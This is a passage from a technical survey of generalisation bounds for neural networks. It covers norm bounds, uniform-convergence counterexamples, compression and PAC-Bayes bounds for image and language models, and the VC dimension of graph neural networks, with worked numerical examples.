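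Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended path-norm bounds to networks with biases, pooling and connections that skip layers. For ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on ImageNet, the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the measured generalisation error. Removing many of the weights lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, so for a fixed path norm, lowering it by 30 orders of magnitude would take 10⁶⁰ times as many images.

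*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) compares bounds on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The paper's own bound, which is based on compressing the network, is orders of magnitude smaller than all the earlier norm bounds. The closest of those is the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues. *Bound to Disagree* (2026), by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, still lists both norm bounds and VC bounds as vacuous for deep networks.

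Norm bounds can get worse with more training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. They stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4.

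The spectral bounds of Bartlett et al. and Neyshabur et al. grew at least like n^0.68, where n is the number of training examples. With ten times as much data, the test error falls by a factor of 2.7, while these bounds grow almost fivefold. A parameter-count bound would shrink by a factor of 3.2. The norm bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch of examples, so their growth depends on the training settings.

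### Whether the bounds rank networks correctly

A bound that is much too large could still be informative if it were larger for networks that generalise worse. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) notes that rescaling a measure, or applying any increasing function to it, does not change how it ranks networks, so loose constants do not matter.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures this way. They combined three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until its training loss reached the same low value, and discarded the few that did not reach it.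 Repeats and a second image dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

Each measure was scored by Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure orders correctly by generalisation gap minus the share it orders incorrectly. A perfect measure scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average.

A measure can get a high τ by tracking a single setting. For example, a measure that ranked networks correctly by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the scores over all seven settings. On this controlled score, the depth-only measure gets 0.11.

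| Measure | Overall τ | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

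The spectral bound ordered only about 23 per cent of pairs of networks correctly, which is worse than chance, mainly because deeper networks in this collection generalised better but had larger spectral bounds. Parameter counts failed for the same reason. Dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms. The path norm ordered about 69 per cent of pairs correctly. Sharpness measures, which estimate how much one can perturb the weights before the training error rises, did best.

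The path norm's good result may not carry over to other training settings. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on Fashion-MNIST and changed one setting at a time. With stochastic gradient descent and few training examples, the path norm was about 10⁵. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, lowered it to about 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶, and the test error barely changed.

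Zhang and Louis argue that a measure based on the raw size of the weights can change even when the function the network learns does not, so its sensitivity to the optimiser does not only reflect differences in the function. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, multiplying certain weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same functions as training with an exponentially growing learning rate, under which the weights can become arbitrarily large. The measure then grows without limit while the test error stays the same.

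Parameter counts are stable in these tests only because every network with a given architecture has the same count, so they cannot explain why one training run generalises better than another.

### A case where every uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that better norms may not be enough, because the problem can lie in uniform bounds themselves. They show that a uniform bound can be nearly vacuous even when the class is made as small as possible, containing only the classifiers that training returns on typical samples.

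Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on n inputs, each with a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is unrelated to the label and has D independent normal coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero weights, which adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

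Let n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000.

1. On a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1. The classifier is wrong only if this number outweighs the signal, which happens for about 4 inputs in 100,000.
2. On a training input, the noise weights contain that input's own noise vector, which contributes another 32y. The output is about 36y, so the training error is zero.
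3. Now reverse the noise in every training input but keep its signal and label. The output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

The reversed sample is as likely as the original because normal noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may fail on a share δ of samples, so if δ = 0.05, it must hold for both the sample and its reversal for at least 90 per cent of samples. The classifier trained on such a sample belongs to the class the bound covers. Its error on the reversed sample is 1, while its expected error is 0.00004, so the bound must be at least 0.99996.

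The usual norm bound for linear classifiers is also uninformative here. It is proportional to the length of the inputs times the length of the weight vector, divided by γ√n, where γ is the margin. The inputs have length about 5.7, the weight vector has length 6√n and γ is 36, so this quantity is about 0.94 for every n. The weights grow with the training set, much as they did on MNIST.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a sample with the same distribution as the original, and the network got essentially all of the moved points wrong. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions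 around the training points. These distortions hardly affect new inputs, but they are enough to make a uniform bound uninformative.

### Bounds that avoid the counterexample

On the reversed sample, the training error is much higher than the expected error. A guarantee only has to exclude training error much lower than expected error, but Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing proofs limit the gap in both directions. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) suggests covering only predictors with zero training error on the sample at hand. Such a bound does not have to cover the classifier on the reversed sample, because the classifier gets that sample wrong. The finite-class bound for networks without training errors already has this restriction.

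*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) proves a generalisation bound for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The bound covers all predictors that fit the training data exactly and have a sufficiently small norm. It explains benign overfitting, in which a predictor fits noisy labels exactly but still predicts new data almost as well as possible. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

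Another approach is to apply the uniform bound to a simplified version of the trained predictor, which Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) call a surrogate in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. The generalisation gap of the original predictor is at most the gap of the surrogate, plus the differences between the two in expected error and in training error.

They illustrate this with inputs of D random bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learner labels every input correctly, except that it mislabels any input made by flipping every bit of a training input, unless that flipped input is also in the training set. With n training inputs, its training error is zero and its expected error is at most n/2^D, but the sample of flipped inputs rules out any useful uniform bound.

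The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with random bits. This leaves the expected error unchanged but makes the surrogate correct on almost all of the opposites. For D = 40 and n = 1,000, replacing 20 bits gives a bound of about 0.7 per cent on the original learner's expected error, and replacing 30 bits gives about 0.0005 per cent. In practice, it is hard to find a surrogate that is both simple and close to the trained network.

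### Why no bound is tight for every problem

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on the accuracy of any formula that estimates expected error from the hypothesis class, the training set and the trained network, including formulas that are not uniform bounds. If the class has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, every such formula is off by about 1/8 or more for many combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution.

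The proof takes d points that the class shatters, draws inputs uniformly from them, and labels them at random. A sample of n examples leaves at least d − n points unseen. Two learners can return the same network on the same sample. The first always returns this network, which is the correct function in its case, so its error is 0. The second picks any function that fits the sample and is wrong on about half of the unseen points, so with n = d/2 its error is about 1/4. The formula uses the same information in both cases, so it must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

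The condition on d is easy to meet. Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + D parameters can fit any labelling of n points in D dimensions. A network with 4n + D parameters can therefore shatter 2n points, which takes only about 200,000 parameters for CIFAR-10.

A formula may do better if it also depends on the learning algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that such formulas are limited too. They use parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than bits, more than one parity function can fit the sample, so the learner has to prefer some to others. Its error is 0 if the true function is among those it prefers and can be 1/2 otherwise, even though the training sets look much the same. For a deterministic learner with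 this kind of preference and at least six examples, any estimate of its error is off by 0.25 or more at least 32 per cent of the time, averaged over the possible parity functions.

These theorems do not show that a bound is loose for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the results cover. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for networks with many more parameters than examples should state which distributions or learning algorithms it is meant for.

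### Using information about the data

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, suggests building information about the distribution into bounds through unlabelled data, which is often cheap. Bazinet and colleagues do this with a surrogate. The trained network can be wrong on an input only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

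The surrogate can be a compressed network with a good bound. Measuring how often the two networks disagree requires only new, unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. Suppose the surrogate's error is guaranteed to be at most 5 per cent, and the two networks disagree on 3 per cent of 10,000 new inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99 per cent confidence their true rate of disagreement is at most 4.5 per cent, so the original network's error is at most 9.5 per cent.

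Bazinet and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds this way for image classifiers and for the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they used to classify product reviews. The method places no restrictions on the architecture or the training procedure. However, it does not explain why the original network generalises, because the bound depends on that network only through its agreement with the surrogate.

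Zhang and Louis examine a bound that uses the training labels more directly. It depends on the probability that random weights fit the training data, the same quantity that Buzaglo and colleagues use. On two-category versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound is non-vacuous and ranks the datasets correctly by difficulty, while a PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave almost the same value for all three. To compute the probability, they approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a model of infinitely wide networks, so the bound does not reflect the choice of optimiser. Like the result of Buzaglo and colleagues, it applies to a randomly drawn function, not to the network that training returns.

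## Bounds from how few bits describe the trained network

The finite-class bound uses the same number of bits for every network of a given architecture. For a network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits, that number is 80,000, even if the weights follow a simple pattern. A small change to the union bound makes the number of bits depend on the trained network, so a network with a short description needs fewer examples for the same guarantee. This change has led to non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet classifiers and for language models with a billion parameters.

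### Dividing the failure probability unequally

The finite-class proof gives every function an equal share, δ/|H|, of the failure probability. Suppose instead that, before seeing the data, we give each function h a prior weight P(h), such that the weights add up to at most 1, and then the share δP(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected error of h exceeds its training error by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δP(h) gives each function its own tolerance. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

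R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If all functions have the same prior weight, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. The bound holds even if the prior is not a correct belief about the data, but a badly chosen prior makes it weak.

The class can now be infinite, as long as its functions can be listed in a sequence. If a network has one weight w that can be any positive integer, the prior P(w) = 1/(w(w+1)) adds up to 1 over all w. The term ln(1/P(w)) is then 2.5 for w = 3 and 13.8 for w = 1,000. Every network has a guarantee, but because this term grows without limit, no single number of examples gives all of them the same tolerance.

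A convenient way to choose a prior is to choose a prefix code, which assigns each network a string of bits so that no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin many times and write the results as bits, the sequence starts with a particular string of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). It can start with at most one network's string, so the probabilities of all the networks' strings add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. Therefore P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) is a valid prior, where ℓ(h) is the length of the string for h, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes ℓ(h) ln 2.

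### A network that compresses to 2,000 bits

Suppose the code describes a trained network with 10,000 8-bit weights in 2,000 bits. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires (2,000 ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.005, or about 278,000 examples, compared with 11.1 million for the finite-class bound. If the network makes no training errors, 28,000 examples are enough instead of 1.1 million. A network with a billion weights and a 2,000-bit description would have the same guarantee, because the bound depends on the length of the description rather than the number of weights.

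No code can shorten every description. There are fewer than 2^2,001 strings of at most 2,000 bits, so a code can give descriptions that short to only a tiny fraction of the 2^80,000 weight settings. The bound improves only if training ends at one of these settings, and the code must be fixed before training.

### Describing a network by a few coordinates

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, train networks so that they have short descriptions.

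1. They restrict training to a subspace. The weights equal random starting weights plus a fixed random matrix times a vector of k coordinates, and training changes only these coordinates. A random seed, fixed in advance, generates the starting weights and the matrix, so the description has to contain only the coordinates.
2. They quantise the coordinates, replacing each with the nearest of c values. Training adjusts these values too.
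3. They encode the result with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values. If value j makes up a fraction pⱼ of the coordinates, the average cost per coordinate is the entropy E = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ. The total is at most ⌈kE⌉ + 2 + c(16 + ⌈log₂ k⌉) bits, where the last term pays for the list of values and their frequencies.
4. They pay for every choice made along the way. If they try several learning rates or subspace sizes and keep the best, the description must include the choice. Picking one of m options fixed in advance costs log₂ m bits.

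This is one way to compress the 10,000-weight network to about 2,000 bits. With k = 880 coordinates, c = 7 values and an entropy of 2 bits, the formula gives 1,944 bits. Encoding k, a whole number up to 10,000, adds 14 bits, and encoding the choice among eight learning rates adds 3. Recording the length of the description adds about 22 more and makes the code a prefix code. The total is about 1,983 bits.

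### Image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, proved the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. They removed 67 per cent of the weights of MobileNet, a small image classifier, and quantised the rest, leaving a 452 KB description (1 KB is 8,192 bits). They then added random noise to the weights, small enough not to hurt accuracy. Since many nearby settings work equally well, the description does not have to specify exactly one, which saves 102 KB by the PAC-Bayes theorem.

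The remaining 350 KB still amounts to more than two bits for each of the 1.2 million training images. The noisy network's training error was 35 per cent, and the square-root bound would put its expected error above 120 per cent. Zhou and colleagues used a version by Olivier Catoni that is tighter for long descriptions. Apart from small terms, it is

R ≤ (1 − exp(−γR̂ − K/n)) / (1 − exp(−γ)),

where K is the description length times ln 2, plus ln(1/δ), and γ is any positive number. With γ = 4 it gives about 97 per cent, close to the 96.5 per cent that they report. Guessing among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, so the bound is non-vacuous, but only just.

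Lotfi and colleagues made the descriptions much shorter. The table shows their bounds on the error rate, which hold with 95 per cent confidence.

| Dataset | Description, trained from scratch | Bound, trained from scratch | Bound, starting from a network trained on other images | Bound, starting from a network trained on part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 12% | 9% | 1% |
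| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 KB | 33% | 28% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58% | 35% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 46 KB | 94% | – | 41% |

The subspace accounts for much of the improvement. When Lotfi and colleagues used pruning instead, the description of the MNIST network grew from 0.4 to 6.5 KB and the bound rose from 12 to 48 per cent.

Unlike a parameter count, description length can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. Each random CIFAR-10 label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the labels for all 50,000 training images contain about 20 KB. A description of a network that fits them all also determines the labels, so for almost every random labelling it cannot be much shorter than 20 KB. This is about 17 times the length for true labels, and the bound is vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues confirmed this in experiments,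 where the bound was 100 per cent for every subspace size.

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect when they pruned 56-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. They could always remove half the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy fell faster when more labels were random.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct one. This loss can be arbitrarily large, but the bound requires a loss with a maximum. The usual solution is to mix the model's predictions with a small share α of the uniform distribution. With α = 0.001 and 50,000 possible tokens, the loss cannot exceed ln(50,000/0.001), or 17.7, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing.

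Lotfi and others later applied the subspace method to language models. Bazinet and colleagues describe the technique, SubLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter within a random subspace and then quantises and encodes the coordinates. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses adapters in a similar way for models that learn from automatically checked answers. This setting is harder because the model generates its own training data, so the examples are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

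In 2025 Marc Finzi and co-authors obtained non-vacuous bounds for whole language models by quantising every weight to 4 bits. Their bound, as Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state it, is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + a ln v + (s + √2) √a,

where v is the number of possible tokens, s measures how much the loss varies, and a is the description length times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens, plus a small term for the failure probability. Suppose developers train a model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio. At 4 bits per parameter, a is 0.14, and the terms without s add 2.0 to the training loss. At 1 bit per parameter they would add only 0.6.

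Qiu and colleagues get close to 1 bit per parameter at this ratio by describing the training run instead of the weights. An older method, prequential coding, describes the trained network by its training data, compressed with the help of the partly trained network. Anyone with the starting network and the training rule can rebuild the trained network from that data. However, this description includes all the unpredictable detail of the text. At 4 bits per token, two billion tokens take 8 billion bits, which is 80 bits per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters.

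Requential coding needs far fewer bits. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, picks one of them by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on the accepted batch, and the description records only which candidate was picked. This takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two are similar. The receiver generates the same batch, repeats the training step and ends with the same student.

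With this code, larger models needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. The resulting bounds improved with model size and were tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy. The code length grows as a model trains repeatedly on the same text. In a test with 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, which agrees with the gradual overfitting observed.

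Qiu and colleagues calculate the description length from a theorem instead of producing the descriptions, because finding the accepted candidates would take a number of draws that grows exponentially with the KL divergence. They show that the actual length stays close to the calculated one. The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way.

A simpler estimate subtracts the final network's code length for the training data from the prequential length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, found that this difference had a correlation of about 0.92 with the generalisation gap across 540 networks on CIFAR-10. Qiu and colleagues point out that the difference is not the length of a valid description. Yang's group proves a bound for the error on a fixed, finite test set, but it includes a term for describing which examples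 were used for training, and this term alone is so large that the bound can never exclude a test error of 100 per cent. The correlation is therefore better evidence for the estimate than the bound is.

### From the compressed network to the original

The bounds so far apply only to the compressed network, which may perform worse than the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend the guarantee to the original by adding a bound on how often the two networks disagree. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, their compressed version was a network trained on half the data plus an adapter of about 250 bits.

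| CIFAR-10 | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 15.0% | 20.2% |
| Original network | 5.8% | 35.1% |

The original network is better but has the weaker guarantee, because the two networks often give different predictions. A norm bound for the original network was 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent. For the product-review classifiers, whose loss cannot exceed 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, although both had test losses of about 0.01.

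*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces a language model with a version that uses only a limited pool of its internal features. Describing a choice of at most 1,000 features out of 16,000 takes about 5,400 bits. The bound covers the original model because it includes terms for the accuracy lost in the replacement.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, also bound the original model's average gap by bounding the gap of a projected and quantised copy and adding the difference between the two gaps. For some convex learning problems where earlier information-based bounds did not shrink with more data, their bound shrinks like 1/√n. They do not compute it for trained deep networks.

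### Comparison with a held-out test set

The smallest bounds in the table for image classifiers use part of the training data to find a good starting network. The prior favours networks close to it, and the rest of the data determines the bound. Lotfi and colleagues found that the best bound came from hardly changing the starting network, so the remaining data served as a held-out test set. Such a bound explains only the last step of learning, after the starting network has been found. Bazinet and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the best adapter barely improved the network it started from.

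If the aim is only to certify a network, a held-out test is usually simpler and tighter. A bound based on a prior fixed before any training has the advantage of covering the whole learning process and linking good generalisation to the network's short description. However, a network without a short description in one code does not necessarily generalise badly, since it may have a short description in another code or generalise well for a different reason. The impossibility results in the previous section also suggest that no single code can give tight bounds for every problem.

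### Why training would find networks with short descriptions

A short description guarantees good generalisation, but it does not explain why training produces networks with short descriptions. The data are part of the reason, since networks that fit random labels cannot have short descriptions. Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether training needs the randomness of stochastic gradient descent to produce such networks. Training on all examples at once gave almost the same bounds as stochastic gradient descent, with 11.2 per cent instead of 11.6 on MNIST, and 75.3 per cent instead of 74.7 for a residual network on CIFAR-10.

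Another part of the answer may be that simple functions have more weight settings, which is why Buzaglo and colleagues could bound the error of a wide quantised network drawn at random until it fits the data. Equal probabilities for all weight settings give unequal prior weights to functions. If a narrow network with widths N*_ℓ could have produced the labels, the effective number of weights in a fully connected network is at most

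Σ (N*_ℓ N_{ℓ−1} + N*_ℓ), summed over the layers.

The formula counts the weights that must have particular values for the wide network to copy the narrow one. Each neuron in the copy needs the right value for every incoming weight, including zeros for connections from surplus neurons. The number of examples therefore still depends on the larger network's width N_{ℓ−1}, but much less than a count of all its weights does.

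The dependence becomes weaker if each neuron also has a scaling weight that multiplies its input. Setting this weight and the bias to zero switches off a surplus neuron, so the count becomes Σ (N*_ℓ N*_{ℓ−1} + 2N_ℓ). As an example, take 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and labels from a network with hidden layers of 10 neurons. With 8-bit weights, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bounds are:

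| What the bound counts | Weights | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of the wide network | 1,103,001 | 122 million |
| Random draw, ordinary neurons | 12,021 | 1.3 million |
| Random draw, neurons with scaling weights | 5,112 | 570,000 |
| All weights of the narrow network | 1,131 | 125,000 |

This approach requires only that some narrow network could label every input correctly, even if nobody has found it. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small that network would have to be to account for ResNet18's performance on ImageNet. With 2-bit weights and an error of 30 per cent, it could have an eighth of ResNet18's channels, or about 241,000 parameters. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, and ordinary training might not find it even if it does.

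The guarantee covers networks drawn at random, but it also has implications for other training methods. In the example with scaling weights, 1.2 million training examples are enough to push the share of fitting weight settings with an error above 5 per cent below 10^(−2,000), with high probability. Gradient descent would therefore have to be strongly biased towards this tiny share to generalise badly. Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments by Chiang and co-authors in which randomly drawn networks generalised about as well as trained ones. The experiments used at most a few dozen training examples, because random draws almost never fit a larger set.

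## Graph neural networks: bit length, node colours and VC dimension

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network uses the same weights at every node, so it does more computation on a larger graph without having more weights. As a result, a graph network with a single adjustable real weight can have infinite VC dimension, whereas a feedforward ReLU network with a fixed architecture has finite VC dimension even if its weights are real numbers.

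### Message passing and colour refinement

In a message-passing graph neural network, or graph network for short, each node starts with a feature vector, which may encode the type of atom. Every layer then updates all nodes at once, using the features of their neighbours. Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023), in *WL meet VC*, analyse a simple version in which node v gets the new features

σ( M₁h_v + M₂ Σ h_u + a ).

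Here h_v is the node's current feature vector, the sum runs over its neighbours u, M₁ and M₂ are weight matrices, a is a bias vector and σ is the activation function. After L layers, the network sums the feature vectors of all nodes and computes one output from the result. If every feature vector has N entries, the network has W = N(2NL + L + 1) + 1 parameters. For N = 64 and L = 5, this is 41,345, regardless of the graph's size.

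Colour refinement, also known as the 1-WL algorithm after Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, is a much older procedure for comparing graphs. Nodes with the same features start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes that share a colour continue to share one only if they have the same number of neighbours of each colour. The algorithm stops when a round splits no colour.

In a path of five nodes without features, all nodes start with the same colour. The first round of colour refinement separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the three middle nodes, which have two. The second round separates the centre from the nodes next to the ends, and later rounds separate no more nodes.

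Colour refinement distinguishes two graphs if, after some round, they have different numbers of nodes of some colour. After one round, the five-node path and a graph made of a triangle and a separate edge both have two nodes with one neighbour and three with two. Their colour counts differ after the second round, because the ends of the path are next to nodes with two neighbours and the ends of the separate edge are next to each other. Colour refinement can never distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours of its own colour.

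A graph network gives the same output for any two graphs that colour refinement cannot distinguish. Nodes of the same colour start with the same features. If two nodes still have the same colour after the next round, their neighbours have matching colours and therefore matching features, so the layer computes the same new features for both. By repeating this argument for every layer, we find that the two graphs end with the same collection of node features, and therefore the same sum. The result holds for all weights, widths and activation functions. Conversely, two research groups proved in 2019 that a wide enough graph network can distinguish any two graphs that colour refinement can.

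### Graphs with a limited number of nodes

Consider the finitely many graphs with at most V nodes and yes-or-no node features. Let m be the largest number of these graphs that L rounds of colour refinement can tell apart from one another. Morris and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of sufficiently wide L-layer graph networks on these graphs is exactly m.

The VC dimension cannot exceed m, because any m + 1 graphs include two that colour refinement cannot distinguish, and no network can give those two different labels. To show that it is at least m, the proof builds a network that can give any labels to m distinguishable graphs.

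1. The message-passing layers imitate colour refinement, so that nodes have the same features exactly when they have the same colour.
2. The sum over all nodes then determines how many nodes of each colour the graph has. The network combines these counts into one whole number, like the digits of a number in a large base, so each graph gets its own number.
3. For each of the m graphs, one unit checks whether the number is at least that graph's number, another checks whether it is at most that number, and a third outputs 1 if both are true.
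4. The output layer has one weight for each graph. Setting it to 1 or 0 chooses the graph's label.

For graphs with at most five nodes and no features, m can be counted by hand. There are 52 different graphs. One round of colour refinement compares only how many neighbours each node has and distinguishes 49, while two rounds distinguish all 52. The VC dimension is therefore 49 for wide networks with one layer and 52 for those with two or more. The construction needs a width of up to 2Vm, which is 520 here.

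Because indistinguishable graphs must get the same label, such networks compute at most 2^m different classifiers. For m = 52, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound requires about 8,300 examples. But colour refinement can distinguish most of the roughly 12 million different graphs with exactly ten nodes, and for those the bound requires more than a billion examples. A very wide graph network can label each distinguishable graph independently, so a guarantee for the whole class requires about as many examples as there are distinguishable graphs.

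The result extends to more powerful architectures, such as those that compute features for pairs or larger groups of nodes. Their VC dimension is the number of graphs that a correspondingly stronger version of colour refinement can distinguish, so the worst-case guarantee is weaker for architectures that can distinguish more graphs.

Carrasco and Netto (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, prove a similar result for Rademacher complexity, which depends on the sample instead of on all possible graphs. Their bound uses the number of classes into which colour refinement sorts the graphs. A network must give the same output to every graph in a class, so random labels within a class partly cancel. If n graphs fall into k classes and outputs lie between −1 and 1, the average best match with random labels is therefore at most √(k/n).

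In practice there may be little cancellation. Colour refinement sorts the 600 protein graphs of the standard ENZYMES dataset into 595 classes, so at least 590 graphs are alone in their class. Wide enough networks can fit random labels on all of these, so the Rademacher complexity on this sample is at least 0.98 and a bound for the whole class of networks is vacuous.

### Graphs of any size

The number of distinguishable graphs grows without limit as V grows, so arbitrarily wide networks have infinite VC dimension when graph size is unbounded. Morris and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is infinite even for networks with two layers and two features per node. Their proof uses a family of such networks whose weights have a bit length of order b and whose VC dimension is exactly b. If the weights are real numbers, b is unbounded.

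The VC dimension cannot exceed b because the family has only 2^b networks, one for each string of b labels.

The lower bound uses networks that store b labels in the binary digits of one weight, as in bit extraction. An ordinary network needs extra layers to read the digits, but here most of that computation is built into the graphs. If a node has 4^k neighbours with feature 1, adding up their messages multiplies the weight by 4^k, which moves its digits 2k places to the left. The digit that stores the k-th label is then just before the binary point, and the network has to remove the digits in front of it. The k-th graph contains a separate tree for every value that those digits could have. In each tree, the number of leaves on one node equals the number to be subtracted. The subtraction leaves a number small enough to activate the last layer only in the tree with the correct value, and the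 sum over all nodes is the label.

### A worked example with three bits

Daniëls and Geerts (2024), in *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs*, found a simpler construction that needs only one layer and one feature per node. All nodes start with the feature 1. The network has one adjustable weight w, a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1, and node v computes

f( w − number of neighbours of v ).

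The activation f is a triangular bump that rises linearly from 0 at −3 to 1 at −2, falls linearly to 0 at −1, and is 0 outside this interval. It equals ReLU(z + 3) − 2 ReLU(z + 2) + ReLU(z + 1), so three ReLU units can replace it. The network outputs the sum over all nodes.

With b = 3, the weight is a number from 0 to 7, and the network can shatter three graphs, one for each binary digit. Each graph consists of four separate stars, and each star is a hub joined to several leaves. The stars of a graph stand for the four numbers that have a 1 in the graph's digit:

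- graph A, for the fours digit: 4, 5, 6 and 7
- graph B, for the twos digit: 2, 3, 6 and 7
- graph C, for the ones digit: 1, 3, 5 and 7

The hub for the number q has q + 2 neighbours, so it outputs 1 if w = q and 0 for every other whole number w. The weight 5 is 101 in binary, and it gives these outputs:

| Graph | Neighbours of the four hubs | Hub outputs for w = 5 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
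| A | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 8, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The three binary digits of the weight are the labels of the three graphs. For example, the weight 6, which is 110 in binary, labels them 1, 1 and 0. The eight possible weights give all eight labellings.

Each hub has two extra neighbours so that the leaves, which are also included in the sum, contribute 0. Every leaf has one neighbour and computes f(w − 1). Since w is at least 0, w − 1 is at least −1, and f is 0 for all such values. If the hubs had exactly q neighbours and the bump were centred at 0, every leaf would output 1 when w = 1, making the sum wrong.

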